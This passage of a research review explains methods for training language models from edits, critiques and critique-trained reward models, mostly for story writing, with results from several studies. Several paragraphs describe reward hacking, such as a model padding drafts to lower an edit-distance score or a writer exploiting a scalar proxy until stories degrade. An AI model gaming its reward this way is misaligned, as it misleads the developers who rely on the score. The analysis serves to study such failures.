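A simulated user applies a one-line preference and never tires. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of the 2024 set-up with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. Methods that learned from past edits beat the baseline after a single example with GPT-4o, but showing the model earlier edits brought no significant improvement with people. Inferring a running list of preferences did reduce how much people edited, though everyone in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences. When revising summaries for children, people produced versions averaging 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o.

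The study is small, its participants were not editors, and the instructions told them not to spend too long on each summary. It still suggests that simulated edits are more extreme and more consistent than human ones, and so easier to learn from. Simulated users differ from people in other tasks too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models did not necessarily simulate people more faithfully.

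Professional editing is even further from these simulations. The hidden preferences mostly concern format and tone, such as bullet points, emojis or a question-and-answer layout. One of LAMP's writers invented a boyfriend whom the narrator hasn't mentioned to her family, an edit that no such preference would produce. The simulated user's preferences are also fixed, so the model can eventually satisfy them, whereas three professionals given the same paragraph marked different words and repaired them differently. Gao and colleagues had three people edit 20 summaries, but told them which preference to apply. The experiments therefore show that a model can recover a simple hidden rule from thousands of edits. They can't show how large γ is for a professional, or whether the best method would still work with a few thousand edits by people with different tastes.

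### Edit distance as a measure of quality

The cost rule, the bandit and the final test all count changed words. Suppose a story ends with the sentence "She finally understood that her father had loved her all along." Cutting it changes the ending but counts as only 11 words. Replacing twenty adjectives with slightly fresher ones counts as 20. Moving a 200-word scene to an earlier chapter counts as about 400, because each word is counted once as deleted and once as inserted, even if the move improves the book less than the cut.

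Gröner and Chiou found a correlation of −0.32 between edit distance and people's ratings of how well a summary suited its audience, almost the same as LAMP's −0.31. The relationship is weak in both studies, though they differ so much that the close match is partly luck.

Edit distance is an unreliable measure of editing effort. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) found that the usual distances predicted editing time poorly in its own sample of human edits, and that a measure based on how well the texts compress did better. A character count also gives the same score to a factual correction as to a trivial substitution, as *MindCopilot* (2026) points out, even though the correction may take an hour of checking.

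A model trained to minimize this measure could exploit it. The experiments divide the number of changes by the length of the draft, so ten changes score 0.10 in a 100-word draft and 0.05 in a 200-word one. The model could therefore lower its score by adding bland padding, if the editor tolerates it. It could also write dull prose without errors, because an editor who only corrects errors may find nothing to mark. An editor can also leave a draft untouched out of laziness or because they have given up on it. And an editor may do more work on a promising draft than on a hopeless one, in which case the better draft would score worse.

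Edit distance is more useful for choosing training pairs. *DCRM* (2025) proposes that the best pairs for DPO combine a large difference in reward with a small edit distance. A small cut that greatly improves an ending produces such a pair, but the rule that weights edits by distance would give it almost no weight.

The analysis by Misra and colleagues doesn't depend on edit distance, so a developer could use a better measure instead, such as how far a draft's rating falls below the edited version's. LAMP includes these ratings, but they come from the writers who made the edits. Independent ratings would be more reliable, but someone would have to pay for them, and learning from users' edits is appealing because the edits are free.

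## Training on revisions made in response to critiques

When a critic describes a fault in a text, a language model can make the revision. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) trains a model to write the revised text without seeing the critique. Reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF) has the same aim but also scores the revisions, so the model learns from poor ones too.

### ILF step by step

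Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tried the method on 100 critiques. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, gave it its name and tested it on up to 5,000. One round has five steps:

1. **Draft:** a model writes a text y in response to a prompt x.
2. **Critique:** a person writes a critique c of the draft.
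3. **Revise:** a model that can follow instructions reads x, y and c, and writes several revisions.
4. **Select:** a scoring rule picks the revision y′ that best follows the critique.
5. **Fine-tune:** training raises the probability of y′ given x alone.

The final step doesn't use the draft or the critique. In the Miyako's example, the model would receive only the request for a piece about dinners with one's father, and would learn to answer it with the revised opening. The newly trained model then writes the drafts that start the next round.

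The two papers differ most in how they select a revision. In 2022, the researchers converted the critique and each of 20 revisions into vectors and chose the revision whose vector was closest to the critique's. This makes sense if the critique describes the text it asks for, as in "mention that she has already moved out". It makes less sense for "Any restaurant sounds like this", since the closest revision might be one with more about how restaurants sound. In 2023, they instead asked a language model whether each of five revisions incorporated the feedback, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score:

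$$R=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}.$$

The answer depends on how one words the question, so they averaged the scores from five wordings.

### Why the last step is ordinary fine-tuning

Scheurer and colleagues interpret ILF as Bayesian inference, which updates a starting belief in light of evidence. The starting belief, or prior, is the model's current distribution over texts. The evidence is that the text is good. The updated belief, or posterior, is the distribution the model would follow if it wrote as it does now but kept only good texts:

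$$p(y'\mid x,\text{good})\;\propto\;\pi(y'\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y').$$

If the chance that a text is good grows as e^{R/τ}, with τ a positive constant, ILF's target has the same form as the best policy under reinforcement learning's penalized objective, π_ref · e^{r/β}. The two methods have similar targets, but ILF uses critiques to find good texts that the model would rarely write unaided.

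The main derivation in the paper leaves out the prior and defines the target by the score alone, p*(y′ | x) ∝ e^{R/τ}. Training should bring the model close to this target, which means making the following divergence small:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|\pi)=\sum_{y'}p^*(y'\mid x)\log p^*(y'\mid x)-\sum_{y'}p^*(y'\mid x)\log\pi(y'\mid x).$$

The model π doesn't appear in the first sum, so training can only affect the second. That sum is the average log-probability that the model gives to texts drawn from the target, and increasing it is supervised fine-tuning with those texts as the answers.

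Drawing texts from p* directly is impossible in practice, so ILF draws them from the distribution q that the draft, critique and revision steps produce. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each revision the weight p*/q, which is large for a good text that the process seldom yields. But computing q would mean adding up every draft and critique that could have led to a given revision. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that q is the same for all the sampled revisions, and the weights then depend only on the scores:

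$$w_i=\frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau}}.$$

If three revisions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, setting τ to 0.2 gives them weights of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. Setting τ to 0.02 gives the best revision a weight of more than 0.99. ILF takes τ to zero, so it trains on only the highest-scoring revision for each prompt, with the loss −log π(y′ | x). Repeating the round corresponds to expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the posterior (the first four steps) and fitting the model to it (the fifth).

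Both simplifications matter more for fiction than for summaries. A model is much more likely to produce a safe rewording than a surprising one, so assuming equal q removes a correction that would have favoured the surprising one. Scheurer and colleagues mention diverse outputs as an advantage of fitting a whole distribution instead of maximizing a reward. But with τ at zero, the training data contains only one answer per prompt, so the model gets no examples of a request with several good answers.

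### Experiments on summaries

The experiments used GPT-3, a model from 2020, so the results are dated. They still help separate the effect of the critiques from the effects of rewriting, selection and fine-tuning.

In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues wrote critiques of machine summaries of 100 Reddit posts. They then trained GPT-3 on selected revisions made in response to those critiques. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written of their own posts 51% of the time. The figure was 44% when GPT-3 was trained on the unrevised summaries, and 35% for the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 that had written them. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

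For the larger study, the researchers hired 31 annotators. For each post, one annotator compared two machine summaries, criticized a third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. Each critique addressed the summary's most important shortcoming, which was an omission in 77% of cases. Evaluators then compared each method's summaries of 698 new posts with summaries by the annotators.

The table shows how often each method won after training on 5,000 examples. The researchers ran two separate evaluations, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. Standard errors are below 2 points.

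| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on unrevised drafts | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on annotators' summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on selected revisions (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 trained to write a critique and then a revision | – | 26.1% |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, best of 64 | above 31.3% | 45.1% |
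| ILF, best of 64 | – | 50.8% |

For the two best-of-64 rows, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, trained on the annotators' comparisons, chose among 64 summaries.

Scheurer and colleagues conclude that ILF outperforms training on human summaries, but its lead was 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other, so it is safer to conclude that the two did equally well. Even that is surprising, because evaluators liked the human summaries much better than the revisions. The researchers suggest that revisions are easier to imitate, and the revisions were indeed more predictable to GPT-3 than the human summaries. A model may learn more from modest improvements on its own kind of writing than from excellent writing it can't reproduce.

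Comparisons were the more effective signal in this study and also took less time to collect. Annotators took about 61 seconds to compare two summaries, 182 to write a critique and 195 to write a summary themselves. Writing a critique was thus only 7% faster than writing a summary. The saving should be much larger for a chapter, which an editor can criticize in far less time than it would take to rewrite. However, best-of-64 selection requires the model to write 64 summaries whenever a user wants one.

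With critiques and comparisons combined, the model matched the annotators. The researchers infer that the model learns different things from the two signals. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of critiques from the benefit of fine-tuning in general. GPT-3 trained on unrevised drafts already did better than the instruction-tuned model that wrote them, and it might have improved further with best-of-64 selection, but the study doesn't test that combination.

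The promising 2022 result from 100 critiques did not recur with 100 critiques from hired annotators. ILF won 19.6% of comparisons with the annotators' own summaries, the same as training on unrevised drafts and less than the instruction-tuned model without further training. In 2022, the researchers had written the critiques themselves, often stating what the improved summary should contain, and had also judged the results. They had also compared ILF with a lower standard, the Reddit users' own summaries. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to these 72% of the time.

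Another test, run before any training, measured how much the critiques improved the revisions. Evaluators compared each revision with the original draft and checked whether it fixed the fault described in the critique.

| Version | Preferred to the draft | Fixed the main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision with a critique, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
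| Revision with a critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Annotator's own summary | 83.2% | 74.0% |

Asking the model to improve its summary without a critique produced about half of the total gain. The critique helped more with fixing the fault it named than with overall preference, presumably because a summary can improve in other ways. Selecting the best of five revisions added about as much to preference as the critique did. There was no such selection among revisions made without critiques, so we don't know how much rewriting and selection would have improved the summaries on their own.

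Repeating the process gave mixed results. Models that went through two or three rounds did no better than ones trained from scratch on the same number of first-round revisions. A new model trained on all 300 revisions from three rounds won 55.6% of comparisons with the first-round model, but one trained on the 200 revisions from two rounds won only 48.9%. The researchers suspect that a model trained in stages forgets what it learned in earlier rounds.

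Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied a variant of this method to programming in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. They used automatic tests to select the revisions and raised the share of problems a model solved on the first attempt by 10 percentage points.

### When critiques exist only in training

ILF trains the model to imitate only the selected revisions. Song and colleagues wanted to use all the revisions, within reinforcement learning. In their method, RLTF, a model writes a draft y for the prompt x, receives a critique c, and writes a revision y′ for an extended prompt x⁺, which contains x, y and c. A reward R then scores both y and y′ against x. There is no critic when the model is in use, so only the quality of the first draft matters.

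A simple way to train on revisions is to maximize the sum of the draft's reward and the revision's reward. Song and colleagues tried this on story prompts from LitBench, with a language model scoring the results from 1 to 10. The trained model's revisions averaged 8.02, but its first drafts averaged 6.41, lower than the 6.83 average for first drafts from a model trained without critiques. The model had become good at following critiques, but this didn't improve the drafts it wrote without one.

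Their first method, self-distillation, addresses this by treating the model as its own teacher. After reading a critique, the model can write something better than it could before, and training makes that text more likely as an answer to the original prompt. The objective to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x^+)}\left[\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\rho(y')}\,A(x,y')\right],$$

where A is the advantage, the amount by which the revision's reward exceeds some baseline, and ρ is a reference probability that stays fixed during each update. The instructions for the revision tell the model not to mention the critique or its earlier attempt. Otherwise it would learn to write first drafts that refer to criticism nobody has made.

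Setting ρ(y′) to π(y′ | x⁺), the probability with which the model actually wrote the revision, makes the objective exact. If A is simply the reward, the two copies of π(y′ | x⁺) cancel, and what remains is the average reward of a first draft:

$$\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x^+)\,\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi(y'\mid x^+)}\,R(x,y')=\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,R(x,y').$$

The ratio causes trouble in practice, because it multiplies up over every token. In tests on competition mathematics, its logarithm averaged only about 0.13 per token but 142 over a whole answer, which corresponds to a factor of more than 10⁶¹. A few texts with extreme ratios would then dominate training. Song and colleagues instead set ρ to the current value of π(y′ | x), which removes the correction. Each update then follows

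$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x^+)}\big[A(x,y')\,\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big],$$

where ∇ log π(y′ | x) is the change to the model's weights that most increases the log-probability of the revision as a first draft. A positive advantage makes the revision likelier and a negative one makes it less likely. The method no longer optimizes exactly the reward of first drafts, but it was more stable and worked better in their tests on a logic puzzle and on mathematics.

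### Why the baseline must come from first attempts

Reinforcement learning for language models commonly takes the baseline from a group of texts written for the same prompt, so that a text gains probability if it scores above the group's average. Applied to revisions, this rule breaks down when the critiques work well. Suppose a reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model writes 8 revisions, the group size in these experiments. If each revision succeeds with probability p, all 8 get the same reward with probability

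$$p^8+(1-p)^8.$$

Every reward then equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens about 43% of the time when p is 0.9 and 92% of the time when p is 0.99. Training would stall as the revisions became reliable, even if nearly all the first drafts were still failing.

Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first drafts:

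$$A(x,y'_i)=R(x,y'_i)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(x,y_j).$$

If 2 of the 8 first drafts succeed, the baseline is 0.25, and each successful revision has an advantage of 0.75, even when all 8 revisions succeed. The training signal disappears only once all the first drafts succeed too, when the model has nothing left to learn from the revisions.

Stories usually get graded scores, so exact ties are rarer, but the choice of baseline still matters. Suppose three first drafts score 4, 5 and 6, and their revisions score 7, 8 and 9. If the baseline is the revisions' average of 8, the advantages are −1, 0 and +1, so training makes the revision that scored 7 less likely, even though it scored higher than every first draft. If the baseline is the first drafts' average of 5, the advantages are +2, +3 and +4, so training reinforces all three.

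Subtracting each revision's own draft score would also avoid ties among revisions, but a single draft's score is a noisier baseline than an average. The advantage would also be zero whenever the draft and revision both succeed, so the model wouldn't learn from a good text that it may still write only occasionally.

ILF-style selection is a special case of self-distillation. Set the advantage to 1 for a revision that passes the selection and 0 for any other, with no baseline, and the update becomes

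$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x^+)}\big[R(x,y')\,\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big],\qquad R\in\{0,1\},$$

which is supervised fine-tuning on the revisions that passed. The rejected ones have no effect, whereas self-distillation also lowers the probability of a revision that scores worse than the average first draft. In the tests on the logic puzzle and mathematics, this form of selection did worse than self-distillation. Song and colleagues don't report the same comparison for creative writing.

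### Predicting the critique

The second method, feedback modeling, trains the model to write the critique itself. Given a prompt and a draft, it learns to predict what the critic wrote, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(c\mid x,y)\big].$$

Training subtracts λ times this loss from the usual reinforcement-learning objective for the draft and revision. In the experiments, λ was 0.2. This method uses critiques to train the writing model, but developers can also use them to train a separate judge.

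Song and colleagues argue that learning to criticize improves first drafts most when success is rare. If one draft in a thousand succeeds, a model that learns only from rewards needs on the order of a thousand drafts to learn how to change. A critique of each failure gives it a target for every token. Their analysis of a simplified model early in training shows that critiques can change internal features that rare rewards barely affect, but it doesn't prove that those changes improve the model's drafts.

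A model trained this way can also criticize and revise its own work when no critic is available. On a logic puzzle and on mathematics, answers improved over the first few rounds of self-criticism and then levelled off.

Scheurer and colleagues tried a similar method in 2023. Their model, trained to write a critique and then a revision, won 26.1% of comparisons, ten percentage points fewer than ILF. But that model had to write a critique before each final summary, so a poor critique could make the summary worse. Feedback modeling uses predicted critiques to shape the model during training, and the user can still take the first draft.

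### Stories and mathematics

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B using critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B. For creative writing, they trained on LitBench's story prompts and tested the model on new LitBench prompts and on WritingBench, which has 1,000 writing tasks ranging from finance and law to literature. GPT-4.1-mini scored the WritingBench answers using criteria specific to each task. Another comparison method, Feedback Descent, leaves the model unchanged and uses critiques to improve its instructions.

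The table gives results for first attempts. Writing is scored from 1 to 10, and math scores are the percentage of correct answers after training on the DeepMath collection.

| Method | LitBench | WritingBench | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.20 | 5.71 | 37.6% | 2.5% |
| Rewards only, one attempt | 6.83 | 5.92 | 55.8% | 4.2% |
| Rewards for draft and revision | 6.41 | 6.29 | 57.8% | 5.0% |
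| Feedback Descent | 8.25 | 5.30 | 42.4% | 5.4% |
| Self-distillation | 8.80 | 6.71 | 59.8% | 5.8% |
| Feedback modeling | 8.40 | 6.39 | 63.6% | 5.8% |

Both RLTF methods did better than all the others on every test, although on AIME24, a set of 30 difficult problems, the differences amount to less than one problem. Self-distillation was better for writing, and feedback modeling was better on MATH500. Song and colleagues explain the second result by saying that critiques are easier to predict in mathematics. (They call the feedback there "more subjective", presumably a slip for "objective".)

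The gains on LitBench are the largest in the table, but the evidence for them is weaker than in mathematics, where a program checks the answers. A language model wrote the critiques and a language model scored the stories, so training may have taught the learner to produce text that such models score highly. This risk is real because GPT-4o usually chose machine-written paragraphs over published authors' on Synthetic Mirror. The human votes in LitBench don't reduce the risk, because the researchers scored newly written stories and did not measure agreement with those votes. They also trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

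WritingBench provides a partial check because it uses different tasks and scoring criteria. Self-distillation raised the WritingBench score by 1.0 point and the LitBench score by 4.6 points. Song and colleagues attribute such smaller gains to the greater difference between training and test tasks. Over-optimization of the LitBench score would produce the same pattern, and only human readers could distinguish between the two explanations.

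Feedback Descent improved the model's instructions using 20 training prompts, without changing its weights. This raised the LitBench score from 4.20 to 8.25, which is 88% of the gain from self-distillation. The result suggests that the untrained model could already write stories that scored well, and that critiques of stories mostly gave it general guidance about what the judge rewarded. On WritingBench, where many tasks are not stories, Feedback Descent did worse than no training.

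The scores for revisions support the same conclusion. Before training, a critique raised the average LitBench score by 1.64 points, from 4.20 to 5.84. After self-distillation it added only 0.40, from 8.80 to 9.20, so first drafts already included most of the improvement a critique would have brought, though scores near the top of the scale also leave less room for improvement. On MATH500, a critique still raised accuracy from 59.8% to 76.5% after self-distillation, almost as large a gain as before training.

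A likely reason is that critiques in mathematics tend to concern one problem. In a published example, the learner found the right method but added 54,872 and 1,969 incorrectly. The critique gave the correct sum and the revision used it, which fixed that answer but wouldn't help with the next problem. By contrast, advice such as "use concrete detail" applies to almost any story. If most critiques of the stories were this general, the experiment shows that a model can absorb general preferences, but gives little evidence about whether it can learn to fix faults specific to one plot.

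We also can't tell how much the content of the critiques contributed to the writing results. For a logic puzzle and for mathematics, Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, and self-distillation did worse. They report no such test for stories, but it would be worth running because revision without any critique produced about half of the improvement in the summarization study.

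### Acting on a critique and recognizing the result

ILF and RLTF both depend on a model that can revise text according to a critique. Scheurer and colleagues first tested this ability on a simple task, removing up to three named insults from a sentence without changing anything else. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion and less than 2% for the smaller ones. The researchers therefore used only the largest models for their other experiments. Size is no longer a good guide to this ability, since the model trained in RLTF had only 8 billion parameters and could still improve its stories after a critique.

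Models' ability to revise also depends on what the critique asks for. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that models repair purple prose fairly well but fill in missing detail with more generalities. A request to cut the chopsticks from the Miyako's opening is therefore easier to satisfy than a request to explain why the father and daughter keep coming back. Critiques that make several points are also harder to act on. Chen and colleagues found that their model repaired programs less effectively when the feedback addressed more than one bug, and editors' notes on a story usually raise more than one problem.

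When no revision succeeds, ILF still trains on one of them, because it always keeps the best of the five. In the summarization study, the chosen revision fixed the main fault only 57.4% of the time. At that rate, more than two in five training targets would still contain the fault, which an annotator had spent three minutes describing. RLTF handles failed revisions better in principle, because it lowers the probability of any revision that scores below the average first draft. This works only if the failure lowers the revision's reward.

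The selector is the other weak point. In the larger study, the 2022 method of matching vectors chose a better revision than random selection 48.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. Asking a language model whether the revision followed the critique did slightly better, at 56.0%, and a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons reached 63.3%. Picking the longest revision reached 65.0%. That rule suits short summaries, whose usual fault is a missing fact, but it would probably work badly for fiction, since LAMP's writers deleted text more often than they added it.

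A revision can also follow a critique without improving the text. It can supply the missing reason for the dinners but ruin the rhythm of the paragraph, and ILF's selector checks only whether the revision follows the critique. WQRM can compare the prose of two revisions but doesn't take the critique as input. A selector for fiction would need to check both the prose and whether the revision follows the critique. In RLTF, a single score for the whole text decides which revisions the model learns from, so a precise critique doesn't help if the judge gives a higher score to a revision that replaces the chopsticks with a line about unspoken love.

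## Teaching a reward model from critiques

ILF and RLTF use a critique to improve a draft and then train the writing model on the result. A critique can also teach a reward model how the critic judges, which can then score the thousands of drafts the critic has no time to read. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on short stories. They also trained a reward model on the same expert's scores without the critiques, which allows a fairly direct comparison of written critiques with numerical scores.

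### The training loop

The writing model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, had to write stories of about 1,000 words on topics of one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each story, covering both specific lines and the overall reading experience, then discussed and gave a score from 0 to 100. Its instructions described a critic who demands logical coherence, dislikes clichés and explicit philosophical musings, and has no preference among themes.

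The proxy reward model started as another copy of Qwen3-8B. This imitates a developer whose experts judge better than any model that is cheap enough to score every draft. Training then repeats four steps:

1. **Train:** reinforcement learning improves the writing model against the proxy's scores.
2. **Stop:** the researchers pause when the expert's scores begin to fall, or after a fixed number of steps.
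3. **Criticize:** the expert grades fresh stories from the current writing model.
4. **Update:** the researchers adjust the proxy using these gradings, then resume training the same writing model.

The critiques need to be fresh because the writing model changes, and a proxy that has learned from critiques of its early stories may misjudge its later ones. Ye and Benton checked this by training the original Qwen3-8B from scratch against proxies from different rounds, the first of which had learned only from critiques of the original model's stories. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original model's. After several hundred steps of training, the proxies from later rounds agreed with the expert better, and only they produced the full improvement.

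### Measuring the improvement

Ye and Benton report each result as the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the achievable improvement that a method delivers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{S_{\text{method}}-S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{max}}-S_{\text{start}}},$$

where each S is the expert's average score for a model's stories. To find S_max, they trained Qwen3-8B directly on the expert's own scores for more than 100,000 stories, which raised the average by 39 points. A PGR of 35% therefore means about 14 points, and 80% means about 31.

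The maximum depends partly on when the researchers chose to stop training. Further training on the expert's scores led to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs become very similar, and the researchers picked the stopping point by hand. A different stopping point would have changed every percentage.

Without critiques, the proxy can still grade stories using the expert's instructions. Training against it recovered only 8% of the gap, or about 3 points, and over-optimization began within a few hundred steps. These runs had no penalty for drift from the starting model, which may have made over-optimization begin sooner.

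### Putting critiques in the prompt

Updating the proxy takes the least compute when only its instructions change. In one version, the expert model compared its grading of 10 stories with the proxy's and used the comparison to write a rubric. The researchers generated 20 rubrics, tested how well the proxy's scores agreed with the expert's under each, and averaged the scores from the best three. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded 100 more stories to check for over-optimization.

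Rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert samples, each a story with the expert's grading. Direct training used roughly 50 times as many. Each rubric took only 10 samples to write, and most of the samples were used to choose rubrics and check progress. Almost all of the improvement came from the first rubrics. In later rounds, nearly every story soon scored high on the new rubrics, and the expert's average score didn't rise further.

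Ye and Benton also put complete gradings into the prompt as examples. Five examples shared by all topics were largely ineffective, even when the proxy's scores at first agreed well with the expert's. Separate examples for each topic recovered about 35% with around 5,000 expert samples, but that run ended with very long stories that switched between languages. Choosing stories that were hard for the proxy to grade worked no better than choosing them at random.

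A second experiment suggests that written instructions help a more capable proxy less. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. Haiku recovered 39% of the gap when it graded with the expert's instructions alone and about 35% with rubrics. Fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the expert samples that direct training needed.

### Fine-tuning on critiques

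Fine-tuning changes the proxy's weights instead of its instructions. In the simplest version, the proxy learns to reproduce the expert's critique of a story, discussion of the score, and the score itself. Training on a small number of these gradings made the proxy agree with the expert less than before. Agreement improved only with thousands of gradings and several passes over them.

The other version is context distillation. The proxy reads a story and the expert's critique, then writes its own, better-informed grading. The researchers discard any grading that mentions the critique and train the proxy to write the rest from the story alone. RLTF's self-distillation uses the same idea to train a writer. Ye and Benton ran context distillation once with the expert's complete grading and once with only the critique, so the proxy never saw an expert score in the second run.

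| What the proxy learned from | Expert samples | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Grading instructions only | A few, for checking | 8% |
| Rubrics in the prompt | About 3,000 | Up to 35% |
| Examples in the prompt, separate for each topic | About 5,000 | About 35% |
| Full gradings, smallest run | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Full gradings, middle run | 9,000, then 4,500 per update | About 80% |
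| Full gradings, largest run | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% |
| Critiques without scores | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Scores without critiques | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | Over-optimized within 200 steps of each update |

The smaller runs ended at about 80% mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton used the same training settings for every method and suggest that tuning them might have prevented the instability.

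### Critiques compared with scores

The last two rows of the table show that critiques without scores did as well as complete gradings in runs of the same size, while using only scores did much worse, even with between six and seven times as many expert samples. Each update sharply improved the scalar model's agreement with the expert on the writing model's current stories, so the scalar model was learning. But that agreement declined within a few hundred steps, and the expert's scores fell with it.

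This comparison tests the value of written critique more directly than the studies of edits and summaries, in which each signal came from a separate task. The same expert graded stories by the same kind of writer, and the researchers kept or removed the critique. The writing model produced 64 stories at each step, so it had written fewer than 13,000 when it began to exploit a scalar reward model trained on at least 20,000 graded stories.

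A likely explanation is that many features of a story can predict its score. If the better stories in a batch happen to have shorter sentences, a scalar model can fit the scores by rewarding short sentences, and the writing model will soon write only short sentences. A critique that praises a character's change of mind directs the proxy to look for such changes in other stories. To get a high score from this proxy, the writing model must write a story that the proxy critiques favourably, which is harder to do by accident.

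The two kinds of proxy also grade differently, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the critiques. The scalar model reads a story and outputs a number from an added layer, while the others write an assessment first. Some of their advantage could come from writing an assessment, regardless of what the expert's critiques contained. Ye and Benton could separate the two effects with a proxy that writes its own reasoning but learns only from whether its scores match the expert's.

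In either case, the writing model receives only a number, and the critique affects it only by making that number more reliable. In RLTF, by contrast, the writing model reads the critique and revises its story.

### Predicting progress from agreement

It would save a lot of computing if developers could tell whether a proxy is good before training against it. Ye and Benton use a simple approximation. Let A_pr(x, y) be a story's proxy advantage, the amount by which its proxy score exceeds the average for the same prompt, and let A_exp(x, y) be the same quantity for the expert's score. A small training step changes the probability of each story roughly in proportion to its proxy advantage:

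$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x)\approx \eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y),$$

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying each change by the expert's score R_exp and adding up gives the change in the expert's average, J_exp:

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{pr}}\,R_{\text{exp}}\big]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{pr}}\,A_{\text{exp}}\big].$$

The two expressions are equal because the proxy advantages for a prompt average to zero, so subtracting the expert's mean doesn't change the result. For a single prompt, the last average is the correlation between the two advantages multiplied by both standard deviations. If the correlation is positive, training against the proxy should raise the expert's scores.

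Suppose the expert gives three stories 70, 60 and 50, and the proxy gives them 60, 66 and 54. The expert advantages are 10, 0 and −10, the proxy advantages are 0, 6 and −6, and their correlation is 0.5. Training on the proxy's scores would favour the second story, which the expert considers average. It would also make the worst story rarer, so the average expert score should still rise.

The correlation helped in choosing between proxies of the same kind. Rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to better stories. It was less useful for comparing different kinds of proxy, since some prompts with examples agreed well with the expert but were over-optimized sooner than rubrics. Measuring the correlation cleanly also takes about a thousand expert gradings.

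The prediction failed in later rounds of rubric training, where the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's scores fell. Ye and Benton found that the approximation generally overestimated progress and mostly predicted gains even when the stories were getting worse. They suggest that stories improve gradually but can get worse suddenly, as when they become incoherent or far too long.

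The derivation also covers only one small step and the stories the model already writes. A proxy can rank those stories correctly and still overrate a kind that is rare now but will be common 50 steps later.

### An AI model in place of the expert

No person read the stories in this experiment, so the percentages measure how well Qwen3-8B learned to satisfy Claude Opus 4.1. On the creative-writing benchmark in *Beyond Correctness*, a closely related model, Claude Opus 4, agreed with human annotators on 61.0% of English pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

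Xia and colleagues found that the kind of text also matters. A widely used method of scoring stories with a language model picked the better of two stories 94% of the time when both were machine-written, but only 54% of the time when a person had written one of them. The 94% may be too high, since language models helped to label the test. Even so, such a judge might rank a model's drafts sensibly without being able to guide the model towards the best human writing.

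The AI expert was also more consistent than professional writers are likely to be. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores varied by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. LAMP's writers differed widely in how harshly they scored and how they fixed the same fault. A proxy trained on critiques from several such writers would have to reconcile their tastes or learn each writer's separately.

Human critiques would also cost far more. Recovering 80% of the gap took about 7,500 expert samples, judging by the savings that Ye and Benton report. If a professional needed ten minutes to read and critique each story, the work would take 1,250 hours and cost about $42,000 at the hourly rate LAMP's writers earned. The largest run would cost over $250,000. A large developer could afford this, but the money would buy a proxy for 1,000-word stories only, and an expert needs far longer to read a novel.

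Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with the same data but different random seeds varied noticeably. Small differences between methods, such as any advantage of rubrics over examples for each topic, are therefore in doubt. The difference between the scalar model and the others is easier to trust because the scalar model failed after every update.

### Other judges that write out reasons

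*Beyond Correctness* gives separate evidence on whether judges should write reasons. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres from fiction and poetry to advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts. The researchers removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and left out pairs with large differences in length. Three trained annotators then scored each text from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of them agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point. The texts in the remaining pairs differ mostly in originality, style and emotional effect.

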